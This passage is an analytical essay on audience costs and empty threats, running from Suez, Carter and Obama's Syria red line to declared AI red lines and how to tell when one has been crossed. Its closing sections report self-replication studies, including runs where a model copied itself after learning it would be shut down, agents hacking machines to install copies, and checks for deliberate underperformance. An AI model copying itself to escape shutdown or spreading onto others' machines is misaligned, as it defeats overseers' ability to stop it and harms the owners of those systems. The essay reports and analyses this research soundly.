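Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and several days later a small force gained a foothold at the canal's northern end. The United States then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars when the pound was already in trouble. Britain and France accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and began to withdraw. Nasser was still in power, and Egypt still held most of the canal.

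In August, 59% of British voters approved of the government's overall handling of the dispute, and large majorities supported measures such as freezing Egyptian funds. But when Gallup asked what Britain should do if negotiations failed, only 33% chose military action, while 47% preferred economic and political measures. Later polls included more direct questions about force.

| When Gallup asked | Question | In favour | Against |
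|---|---|---|---|
| September 1956 | Should Britain threaten to send troops unless Egypt agrees to its proposals? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Was Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was Britain right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% |

Eden's position did not collapse after the ceasefire, as would be expected if voters had cared a great deal about the broken ultimatum. On 10–11 November, 53% said they agreed with how he had handled the situation. By December, more people approved of the military action than while it was under way, and a majority was also glad it had stopped. The Labour opposition attacked Eden for using force at all. The Conservatives who attacked the withdrawal had wanted a hard line from the start, and even they mostly kept supporting the government.

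Eden resigned in January 1957. Snyder and Borghard attribute this to his health, though they acknowledge that some hawkish Conservatives may have gently pushed him. His party won the 1959 election with a larger majority. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29% in July 1956 to 39% in March 1957. Most French people had preferred not to fight, and those who did want to fight could blame the British cabinet for stopping.

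One objection is that the threat was not empty, since Britain and France did bomb Egypt and land troops. Snyder and Borghard answer that a token use of force ought to make a failure more embarrassing, and that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum. Their answer is reasonable, but American pressure also gave Eden an excuse that other leaders might not have. Suez shows that a leader can abandon a very public ultimatum without losing the support of voters who disliked it. It cannot show that the penalty was zero, because nobody knows how Eden would have polled without the ultimatum.

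Voters' ignorance doesn't explain the mild reaction either. Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and found that voters learn about their leaders' foreign policy blunders only when a country has both widespread media and a strong opposition. Britain had both in 1956, and Labour made sure people heard about Suez.

Nasser also reasoned differently from the target in Fearon's model. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, he saw films of a huge antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square and dropped his plans to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war. Watching British domestic politics made the threat less believable to him, because he could see how many people did not want Eden to carry it out.

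### The Iran hostage crisis

Jimmy Carter, by contrast, did suffer politically. On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Carter warned of grave consequences if Iran harmed the hostages or put them on trial, but his administration at first ruled out using force to free them. In late November, 70% of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran tried the hostages, and 65% opposed a rescue attempt. Carter's overall approval rating nearly doubled, from 32% before the crisis to 61% in early December.

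Americans then came to want a tougher response than Carter's. By January 58% thought he should have taken stronger action, and in March the public was almost evenly split on whether to do whatever was necessary, including using the military. In a poll on 8 April, 77% said it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum in the first 72 hours. Carter did not publicly threaten military action to free the hostages until 17 April. A week later he launched a rescue mission, which he had to abort.

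Carter's ratings fell further. By June, 74% of Americans rated his handling of the crisis negatively, and in November he lost the presidential election to the more hawkish Ronald Reagan. But Americans had started to turn against Carter months before he made the threat that he failed to carry out. After the failed mission, 70% said he had been right to attempt a rescue and should try again. They complained that he had acted too late and badly, not that he had broken his word. Only 8% of voters said the hostages were the main influence on their choice, and many were also unhappy about the economy.

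Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about a gap between Carter's threats and his actions. The evidence is weaker than for Suez, though, because pollsters never asked about the gap. Some people may have minded the broken threat as well as the weak policy, and the surveys would have missed this. The case can show only that the policy explains Carter's losses well enough without an audience cost.

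Carter's earlier warnings appear to have worked better. After he sent an aircraft carrier towards the Gulf, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, stopped threatening to try or execute the hostages, except in response to an American attack. Iranian leaders knew about the American election, and they evidently believed Carter might retaliate if they killed hostages. But they did not release the hostages when he threatened to use force to free them. Snyder and Borghard conclude that what Carter demanded mattered more than how publicly he demanded it.

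### India in 1962 and Cuba in 1962

Two crises from the same autumn come closer to Fearon's account. India and China had been arguing privately over their mountain border when Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, published their diplomatic letters in 1959. The Indian public was furious with China, and Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose his job if he conceded the disputed territory. He kept pushing troops forward, and in October 1962 China attacked and defeated them.

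Snyder and Borghard argue that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and expected India to win, not because Nehru had publicly promised to stand firm. Nehru also ordered the crucial troop deployments at the end of 1960, after public interest had died down. In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a longer version of his reply, Slantchev treats the same history as an example of audience costs. He argues that the opposition forced Nehru to publish, the resulting outcry made compromise impossible, and China attacked because it recognised that he could no longer concede.

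Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Slantchev allows an audience cost to arise when a leader's own statements make the public more warlike, so that people punish a retreat because they now oppose it. Snyder and Borghard would count that as punishment for the policy rather than for inconsistency. Their definition is closer to Fearon's and Tomz's, and it is better for testing whether inconsistency hurts a leader. But a search based on it could easily miss the effect Slantchev identified. A leader who persuades people that a danger is intolerable may have less freedom to tolerate it later, even if nobody remembers the exact words of the threat.

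During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy worried about a threat he had made. On 4 September 1962 he warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. After American aircraft photographed the missiles, he told his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care. He and his brother Robert privately agreed that he would have been impeached if he had done nothing.

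Yet 70% of Americans had already wanted tougher action against Cuba before they knew about the missiles, and pressure from hawks had pushed Kennedy into issuing the warning. Kennedy had not said what he would do, so his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could point out that a blockade would count as acting. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ignored his own foreign minister's warning that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States, which makes it hard to argue that Kennedy's problems with voters later persuaded him to withdraw them. Snyder and Borghard treat audience costs here as a real but secondary worry that arose because the public was already hawkish.

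### Older crises and the supposed democratic advantage

In 2012 the journal *Security Studies* published a symposium, *Do audience costs exist?*, which centred on Trachtenberg's work. According to *Audience costs*, a set of teaching notes that quotes his article, he examined crises between 1875 and 1962 that involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and ended without war. He found that democratic leaders seldom tried to limit their own ability to back down, and that when their opponents gave way, it was not because they thought voters had limited it.

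Some of Trachtenberg's cases fit this view poorly. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when a French expedition challenged British control of the upper Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his correspondence with France. Trachtenberg thinks Salisbury hoped to calm people down. Instead, so many angry speeches followed that "even minor concessions could not now be made". Salisbury's intentions hardly matter if publication left him with fewer options. But Snyder and Borghard note that the public and several ministers were demanding a firm line before he published anything, and Slantchev believes that British military moves, rather than the speeches, made France withdraw.

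The theory's defenders have a better example in Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, the German foreign minister who in 1911 deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling to strengthen his position in a dispute with France over Morocco. Germany then settled for less than nationalists wanted, and the government suffered heavy political damage. Slantchev considers this exactly what the theory predicts. The people who were angry wanted the gains the government had failed to win, although Kiderlen had helped to make them want these. Germany was also not a democracy, which is a problem for the popular idea that only democratic leaders face audience costs.

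Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, tested that idea. Earlier statistical studies had found that democracies do better in crises, and many scholars credited audience costs. Downes and Sechser found that the data behind those studies contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. The measures of success were also poor, because they did not record whether the target had met the threatening government's demands. Using a new data set restricted to military threats that made demands of the target, Downes and Sechser found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other governments.

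This removes one of the main reasons for believing that audience costs shape real crises, though such costs could still exist. Gartzke and Lupu point out that democracies' advantage depends on Fearon's extra assumption that democratic leaders have stronger domestic audiences. If generals or party rivals can also punish autocrats, audience costs could be common without giving democracies an advantage.

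### Two later tests: Lebanon and Syria

Albert Wolf, a political scientist writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, offers Ehud Olmert as a counterexample to the critics. After the militant group Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in July 2006, Olmert, then Israel's prime minister, publicly vowed to fight until it released them, gave up its weapons and left southern Lebanon. The war ended without achieving those aims. Israelis overwhelmingly disapproved of his performance. He kept his job by bringing more parties into his coalition, but Wolf considers him a lame duck from then on.

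Olmert clearly suffered politically, but it is doubtful that an empty threat was the reason, since he had promised to fight and did. Israelis had good reason to be angry about an unsuccessful war whether or not he had announced its aims. His promises may have made matters worse by giving people a standard to judge him against, but Wolf calls the audience costs limited. The case does not meet Snyder and Borghard's test, which requires a public that had not wanted the war.

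Barack Obama's red line on Syria comes closer to meeting it. In August 2012 he said the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line and change his calculations. A year later, a nerve gas attack killed many people near Damascus. Obama announced he had decided on a military strike, but asked Congress to approve it first. Polls found that more Americans opposed a strike than supported one, and Congress looked unlikely to approve it. He then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to surrender its chemical weapons, and the strike never happened.

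According to Wolf, Americans largely approved of Obama's decision not to bomb Syria. If they had cared mainly about consistency, backing down should have been very damaging to him, since few presidential threats have received so much attention. Wolf compares the decision to the Munich agreement of 1938, when the British and French publics welcomed their leaders' retreat because it had avoided a war. Syria fits Snyder and Borghard's argument better than Fearon's, though it is not a perfect test, because the Russian deal let Obama claim he had achieved something without bombing.

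Approval at home does not show whether foreign governments took later American threats less seriously. To show that they did, a historian would need to find a government that discounted another American threat because of Syria, rather than because it doubted American power or interest in the new dispute. An earlier case suggests this is difficult because people can remember a retreat and still fear the next threat if the country making it is strong enough. In 1994 President Bill Clinton threatened to invade Haiti, a year after American forces had suffered casualties in Somalia, which they later left. Haitian opponents of intervention clearly knew about Somalia, because they gathered on the dock and shouted "Mogadishu!" Haiti's leaders still gave in with an American invasion force on its way, even though only 31% of Americans supported the operation.

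The most important finding for AI is that leaders suffered for inaction mainly when the public already wanted the action they had threatened. Carter faced an electorate that had been demanding force for months, while Eden and Obama backed away from military action that most of their voters had never supported. None of these crises involved regulating a technology, so applying the finding to AI is an inference. If it carries over, a government that declares an AI red line and then ignores a breach should expect trouble mainly from people who already wanted the limit enforced when the government announced it.

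## Whether a body without power can make an empty threat

Eden, Carter and Obama each commanded armed forces, so anyone who heard their threats could sensibly ask whether they would use force. A professor who signs an open letter has no armed forces to use. Whether the professor can bluff depends on what kind of statement the letter makes, and people use the word "threat" for several kinds.

### Threats, warnings, demands, promises and predictions

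In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defined a threat narrowly, as a statement that if the other side takes some step, the speaker will respond in a way the speaker would plainly prefer to avoid when the time came. For example, someone might threaten to blow up the room, with themselves in it, unless you close the window. You know they won't want to do it, so you will ignore them unless they have left themselves no choice.

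In a footnote, Schelling suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser "I'll call the police" is giving a warning, because most householders would do so, while one who says "I'll shoot" is making a threat. A warning gives the other side true information, and the speaker's only difficulty is being believed.

In these terms, Fearon's lock-in turns a threat into a warning, because the president now has reason to fight. Schelling had already seen that a commitment could do this by changing the speaker's incentives, and he regarded telling the other side about it as, in effect, a warning.

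Scientists "warn" about AI in a different, everyday sense. They describe a danger that other people are creating, without saying what they themselves will do about it. This section calls such a statement a prediction to keep the two senses apart.

Schelling found promises harder to define. He first considered defining a promise as a commitment that the other party welcomes, but found a game in which one player's promise makes that player's threat work and leaves the other player with a payoff of 4 instead of 5. He then suggested that a promise is perhaps a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. In the end he treated threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic, in which people bind themselves to respond in a particular way.

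| Statement | Example | What it commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A government says it will shut a developer out of its market for releasing a self-copying model, though its own firms rely on that developer | Doing something it would rather not do |
| Warning | A regulator tells the developer that it will impose the usual fine | Doing what it has reason to do anyway |
| Demand | Scientists tell governments to ban such models | Wanting the ban, and having reasons for it |
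| Promise | The developer says it will never release one | Keeping its word unless the other party releases it |
| Prediction | A researcher says people would lose control of such a model | Having good grounds, and preferably being right |

A declared red line can be one or more of these. In research on audience costs, "threat" covers both threats and warnings, and either is empty if the speaker does not follow through.

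### The argument that campaigners cannot bluff

A speaker can make an empty threat only by saying that it will act. Scientists and campaign groups say that other people should act. So when a developer crosses one of their red lines, these scientists and groups have not failed to carry out a threat, and they incur no audience cost in Fearon's sense.

Fearon's inequality, *w* > −*a*, does not apply to bodies that cannot enforce their red lines, because it describes a choice between fighting and backing down. A campaign group that cannot stop a developer cannot choose to fight. If its audience cost rose from 2 to 8, it would be worse off but would act exactly as before.

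Schelling worked through a similar case, in which a player tries to commit to one choice by attaching a penalty to the other. In his example, the penalty has to be greater than 2 to change what the player does. Anything smaller is "simply a loss" the player inflicts on himself. If a body has only one option, no penalty of any size can change what it does.

The prospect of an audience cost could still affect whether the group speaks at all. If scientists expect ridicule when governments ignore them, those with doubts may keep quiet. A public declaration would then be some evidence that its signatories believe in the danger, but a developer could not learn from it whether anyone would respond to a breach.

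But the argument depends on what the speaker said, and people with very little power can say that they will act. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards who protected shipments of treasure and guaranteed agreements between chiefs. The bards could not defeat a band of robbers, but they could make a threat and carry it out. If a robber approached or a chief broke his word, the bard would announce that he was going to wound himself, and if necessary kill himself or his child. According to the history, the disgrace and the fear of having a bard's blood on their hands usually made even obstinate men give way.

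AI researchers have milder options of the same kind. Suppose a researcher publicly says she will resign if her employer releases a self-copying model, and the employer releases it. If resigning is worth −6 to her and staying after saying this is worth −*a*, she resigns when *a* is above 6, just as Fearon's president goes to war. If she stays, she has made an empty threat, even though she never had the power to stop the release.

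A body without enforcement power can therefore make an empty threat by announcing a strike, a boycott or resignations that then do not happen. It can also claim a power it lacks, and someone may challenge it to use that power. But the signatories of the Global Call did neither, and the argument holds for them and for anyone else who only asks others to act.

### Objections to the argument

The phrase "red line" may suggest that something will happen to whoever crosses it. Obama said only that chemical weapons would change his calculations, but people around the world heard a threat of force. The philosopher J. L. Austin noted in *How to Do Things with Words* that people often perform an act by speaking, such as giving a warning, without naming the act. "There is a bull in the field" can be a warning or a description of the scenery, and the listener has to judge which from the circumstances.

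Some writers on AI include a response in their definition of a red line. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes red lines as proposals to trigger large responses at a particular threshold. Those responses would come from developers or governments, so even on this definition the person who proposes the line has not offered to do anything. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) connects red lines with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. A red line in that sense is a prohibition and needn't contain a threat.

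Obama did not specify what he would do if his red line was crossed, but listeners inferred a military response because they knew he had an air force. When a group of computer scientists declares a red line, listeners can infer a response only by imagining that somebody else will act. The term "red line" may therefore raise false hopes of a response, which is a good reason to use it carefully, but it does not turn the scientists' request into a threat from them.

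The second premise, that issuers only ask others to act, is weaker, because some of the people asking have power. The senior staff of AI developers who signed the Call, for example, could argue against a dangerous project from inside or refuse to work on it. They did not say they would, so they made no threat that could prove empty. But if one of them later led a project that crossed one of the example lines, others could fairly call them a hypocrite. Like an inconsistency cost, the accusation would concern a gap between words and deeds, even though the words were a demand.

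Governments have much less excuse. A head of government who joined September's appeal for mandatory testing was partly addressing their own cabinet, which could introduce a bill. Voters could reasonably take the appeal as a promise to introduce one. Saying a year later that the text had only called for action would be a poor defence.

The remaining objection is that audiences may not notice who promised what. In Tomz's experiment and its later versions, the president who failed to act had also made the threat, so those surveys cannot show how people judge a scientist whose request a president ignored. Trump's confusion of AI researchers with climate forecasters suggests that some people are careless about who said what. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Floridi expects unenforced declarations to weaken one another in a similar way.

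If this happens, the scientists will lose credibility whether or not they deserve to. Distinguishing this loss from an audience cost is still useful because the remedy is different. A president can avoid an audience cost by carrying out the threat or never making it. Scientists who have asked for a law cannot pass it themselves, so they can only keep reminding people of who turned them down.

### Misfires and abuses

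Austin studied utterances that do something, such as make a bet or name a ship, instead of describing something. They cannot be true or false, but they can go wrong. An utterance is a *misfire* if there is no accepted procedure, if the people or circumstances are not right for it, or if those involved do not carry it out correctly and completely. In a misfire, the speaker has not done the thing at all. Some procedures also call for certain thoughts or intentions. A speaker who lacks them, or does not act accordingly afterwards, has still done the thing but has committed what Austin called an *abuse*.

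Austin's example of a misfire is a man who smashes the bottle against a new ship and declares that its name is the *Mr. Stalin*, although nobody had chosen him to name it. Everyone can agree that the ship does not have that name. His examples of abuses include promising with no intention of keeping the promise and declaring war with no intention of fighting. The promise and the declaration have still been made, which is why people can complain about them.

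An empty threat is closest to an abuse, because the leader did make a threat. A leader who never meant to fight is like someone who declares war insincerely, and one who meant the threat but then lost heart failed to follow through.

If a line declared without power fails, it fails in a different way. When scientists announce that a certain kind of AI is forbidden, as if the announcement itself made it so, they are in the position of the man with the bottle, and their prohibition misfires. But they need no special authority to urge governments to forbid it, and their urging succeeds as an utterance even if every government ignores it. It would be an abuse only if the signatories were insincere, for example if a company executive signed while planning to lobby against the treaty.

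Austin said that a speech act that misfires can still have consequences. Someone already married who goes through a second wedding commits bigamy, even though the second marriage is void. Similarly, a prohibition from people with no authority binds nobody, but it might still embarrass a company or influence a minister.

Whether a declared red line binds anybody also depends on the listeners. Austin imagines a man on a desert island telling him to go and pick up wood. Austin can answer that he doesn't take orders from the man, which would be harder to say if the man were captain of the ship they were on. Trump gave the same kind of answer when he told the General Assembly that he rejected global control over AI. But Austin allowed that people can start a new procedure and get away with it, like the first footballer who picked up the ball and ran. If enough governments began to treat a scientists'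 list of red lines as binding, later lists might no longer misfire.

According to CoinGeek, the campaign's website points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind already put certain red lines on AI behaviour into practice. But the authority behind those red lines comes from companies that adopted limits for themselves. *How to read Austin* argues that the conventional effects of an utterance play a major part in Austin's theory. By that standard, the test of a declaration is whether it gives anyone a new obligation, and most declarations about AI give none to anyone outside the signatories.

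### Five hard cases

The researchers who called in Beijing in 2024 for limits on autonomous replication made a demand based on a prediction that systems able to copy themselves freely would be dangerous. Neither the demand nor the prediction is a threat. A breach of the limits would not show that the researchers were mistaken, just as a burglary does not show that burglary is acceptable. But if self-copying systems became common and did no harm, that would count against the prediction. If the researchers had written that such systems are hereby banned, the ban would have misfired, but readers could still have taken it as a strongly worded demand.

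The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* resembles the Suez ultimatum in making a demand and setting a deadline, but it lacks a threat of force. The campaign has since become more specific. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that its workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. Even a more detailed list will remain a demand unless the campaigners say what they will do if governments refuse.

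The Call contains a prediction that could cause trouble after the deadline. Its signatories told governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Readers could easily assume that the window closes at the deadline, the end of 2026, although the signatories did not say so. A campaigner who asks for the same treaty in 2027 will have to explain why there is still time.

Summit communiqués are harder to classify because the verb changes from one to the next. At Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* presented as an agreement to set red lines, and 16 developers signed separate safety commitments. The final text from Bridgetown in November was a demand that governments, companies and foundations invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework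 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Two weeks earlier, the signatories in Paris had made a promise. They used the words "we commit" in their text, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces. Six governments, four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. Yoshua Bengio signed for one of the civil society organisations, LawZero, so he put his name to both the demand in the Global Call and the promise in Paris. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so a company that withholds those results will have broken its promise.

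The signatories also committed to ensure strict compliance with safety standards. A non-profit cannot ensure that OpenAI complies with anything, so its commitment resembles one of Austin's misfires, giving away something that is not yours to give. The declaration sensibly makes each signatory responsible according to its role, which partly avoids this problem, but it leaves the roles vague, so it may be difficult to say afterwards which signatory failed. No signatory threatened to penalise another, so the declaration could become a broken promise but not an empty threat.

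Guterres's request for a framework within a year is also a demand, but his office complicates matters. When he told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with human beings alone", as Xinhua reported, he sounded as if he were laying down a rule. A secretary-general has the authority to address the Council but not to legislate for its members. Austin mentions a wedding at sea that fails because the purser, who is a ship's officer but not the right one, conducts it instead of the captain. Guterres's statement misfires for the same reason if it is heard as a rule, but it succeeds as an appeal, even though major powers were increasingly bypassing the UN during his tenure, according to CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). His repeated calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons may have tired the audience, but they don't leave a threat unfulfilled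 either.

A company that says it will halt its own training is making a promise rather than a threat, because halting would mostly hurt the company itself. This case most closely resembles that of Fearon's leader, since the company can stop and a large enough penalty for breaking its word should make it do so. The promise is an abuse from the start if the company's executives never intended to stop, and becomes one later if they did intend to but carried on training.

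Schelling thought a country close to building a weapon for a perfect surprise attack could have good reason to renounce it, if there were some way to do so, because its enemy might otherwise strike first in desperation. He also thought a promise can be enforced only if some authority can punish and people can tell whether punishment is due. A company's promise to halt may meet neither condition. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* quotes a researcher at a leading developer who thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that people were keeping to such rules. Technology executives who met at the White House in September signed an accord to police themselves, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described as "morally binding".

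A company can also withdraw the promise before its models reach the threshold, although on Schelling's definition only the other party can release it. But a promise to the public has no single recipient who could refuse, so outsiders who want to hold the company to the promise have to rely on a law, a contract or the company's fear for its reputation.

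## When it is unclear whether an AI red line has been crossed

In the surveys that measured audience costs, researchers told respondents that the invader had continued its attack, so respondents never had to work out whether it had crossed the president's line. In a real dispute, people have to decide this for themselves, and those who think nobody crossed the line have no reason to blame anyone for failing to respond.

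In the earlier worked example, fighting was worth −6 to the leader and the audience cost of backing down was 8, so the leader fought. Suppose instead that only a share *p* of the public accepts that the condition for fighting was met, and only those people punish a retreat. Backing down is now worth −8*p*, so the leader fights only if *p* is above three-quarters. If two-thirds of the public accept it, backing down is worth about −5.3, so the leader backs down. A company that has promised to halt training when a model reaches some dangerous ability faces the same calculation, and it often runs the tests that would show the public whether the model has reached it. This extends Fearon's model by analogy and is not a finding about AI.

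Vague wording lowers *p*. A developer can say its model falls short of the line, and a government can say there is nothing to respond to yet. Whoever declared the line also avoids blame, because nobody can show that it failed. Presidents prefer ambiguous threats for much the same reason.

### The Beijing statement of March 2024

At the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, 24 senior Chinese and Western experts signed a list of red lines. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* names among the signatories the Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

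IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. Whether an event crosses one of them depends mostly on a few words in that line.

| Line | What no AI system should do | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself | "without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence | "unduly" |
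| Weapons | Help people design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks | "autonomously"; "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | "consistently" |

The lines on replication and cyberattacks concern what a system is able to do, while the line on power seeking concerns what it does. A laboratory test can therefore show a breach of the replication line even if nothing has gone wrong outside it. Many people who hear that an AI has crossed a red line will imagine something more dramatic than a test result.

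An AI agent that gives itself extra permissions to finish a task has increased its power, but its developer could reasonably deny that it did so unduly. "Substantially" is a little easier to measure, although the signatories named no baseline. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, describes an experiment in which people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used an advanced model had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible protocol than those who used only the internet. That is a large increase, but a protocol is still some way from a weapon, and the signatories did not specify in their statement how much help would be too much.

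The deception line is the hardest to check, because a system that consistently misled its regulators would look to them like one that never had. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found none, but acknowledged that its monitors might have missed some.

The signatories knew their red lines were unfinished. They called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a real risk of anyone crossing them. They also wanted developers to be responsible for showing, through tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. Nine months later, a group of researchers announced that two systems had already crossed one, but there was still no agreed test for checking the claim.

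### Replication

The announcement came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They connected each model to software that let it operate a computer and told it to "replicate yourself". A trial succeeded if the system produced a separate running copy with the same functions, without human help. Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9 of 10, and neither ever refused. In one of the failures, the system shut down the program running its own model.

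Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 5 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. But the Beijing red line is about the ability to replicate, which one clear success is enough to show.

The group then expanded its tests to 32 AI systems and reported that 11 could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Larger models generally did better, with the success rate rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

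OpenAI and Google had tested their own models and reported that the risk of self-replication was minimal. Pan and colleagues at Fudan thought the surrounding software might partly explain why their own results differed. The Fudan software prompted the model to plan several steps ahead, and the companies had not described their software in enough detail for anyone to repeat their tests. The companies had also mostly measured separate skills that replication requires, whereas the Fudan group asked models to replicate themselves from start to finish.

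*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an online commentary, calls the Fudan task "rather trivial" because it consisted of about 30 steps of copying files, starting programs and fixing errors. The commentary compares the result with a stricter standard from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That standard also requires a system to be able to earn money and use it to obtain more computing power, which the Fudan systems did not attempt. Even so, the commentator thought it plausible that the systems had crossed the line.

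Whether the Fudan systems crossed the Beijing red line depends on how one reads "and" in "approval and assistance". In the main trials, a human approved the copying by ordering it, but nobody assisted. The systems crossed the line if self-copying requires both approval and assistance, but not if a breach requires the absence of both.

Reading the line as a limit on ability avoids this puzzle. The researchers' order didn't help the systems make copies, so a system that can copy itself when ordered to presumably has the skills to do it without an order. This reading fits the text best, since the signatories wrote that no system should be "able to" do it, and it makes the Fudan announcement defensible. It also makes the breach less alarming than it seemed from the announcement, because the researchers had already given the systems access to their own files and to a machine powerful enough to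 run a copy. Outside the experiment, a system would have to get those things itself.

The second Fudan paper also contains runs in which a system copied itself without being told to, after it came across signs during an unrelated task that humans intended to shut it down. In those runs, there would be no question of whether a human had approved the copying. Yet AISI stated later the same year that there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The two may be compatible, because the Fudan researchers built the scenario to test for this behaviour, and AISI may not regard such behaviour as spontaneous. But anyone enforcing the line would then also have to define "spontaneous".

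AISI's definition of self-replication requires that nobody has explicitly prompted the model to do it, which would exclude nearly all of the Fudan trials. *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a paper from November 2026, uses a broader definition, under which an agent has replicated itself if it copies the file containing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The paper adds that this is not Darwinian evolution, because the copy is perfect. The Beijing signatories included exact copies in their red line, so the lack of evolution would make no difference to them.

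### Later measurements of replication

AISI measures replication with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering skills such as buying computing power and passing identity checks. On 11 of these tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

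These scores are precise, but they do not settle whether a model has crossed the line. AISI claims only that a model which cannot do the tasks probably cannot replicate, not that a model which passed every task could replicate from start to finish. The benchmark has therefore become less useful for ruling out replication as models' scores have risen.

In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research tested the whole process and made it harder by requiring the agent to break into the next computer before installing a copy there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. The companies' earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, had succeeded in 6% and 0%. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described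 the study as reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication, although the Fudan group had announced the same thing 17 months earlier.

The 81% score fits the Beijing wording less well than some of the lower scores do, even though it looks like the clearest breach so far. The American models were installing copies of Qwen, Alibaba's downloadable model, rather than copies of themselves. The Beijing line covers exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". A copy of Qwen is not an exact copy of Opus, and it is debatable whether its abilities are similar. The Qwen models are better candidates for a breach because they did copy themselves, although they succeeded in between 6% and 33% of attempts.

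Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were also doubtful about what the result meant. The researchers had told the models to replicate and had aimed them at computers that were deliberately made vulnerable. The copied file was about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size would probably attract attention on a well-monitored company network. One expert compared the system to a computer worm with a planner attached.

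The size of the file may not protect anyone for long. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported on work at Anthropic with models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, which can run on much cheaper hardware. These models could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. More capable models, starting with GLM-5.2, could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) pointed out that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. They thought a replicator could soon afterwards spread through devices such as smart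 ovens and cheap television boxes.

Researchers at Fudan announced in December 2024 that AI had passed the self-replicating red line, and researchers at Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that a certain kind of self-replication might be months away. Both can be right, because the Fudan systems copied themselves onto a machine they could already access, whereas Anthropic's researchers were worried about models that find new machines and keep spreading with no central point where anyone could shut them off. The second danger is much closer to what most people would fear from a self-replicating AI. But the Beijing wording does not distinguish between the two, so a developer could dismiss the 2026 warning as old news or the 2024 announcement as premature.

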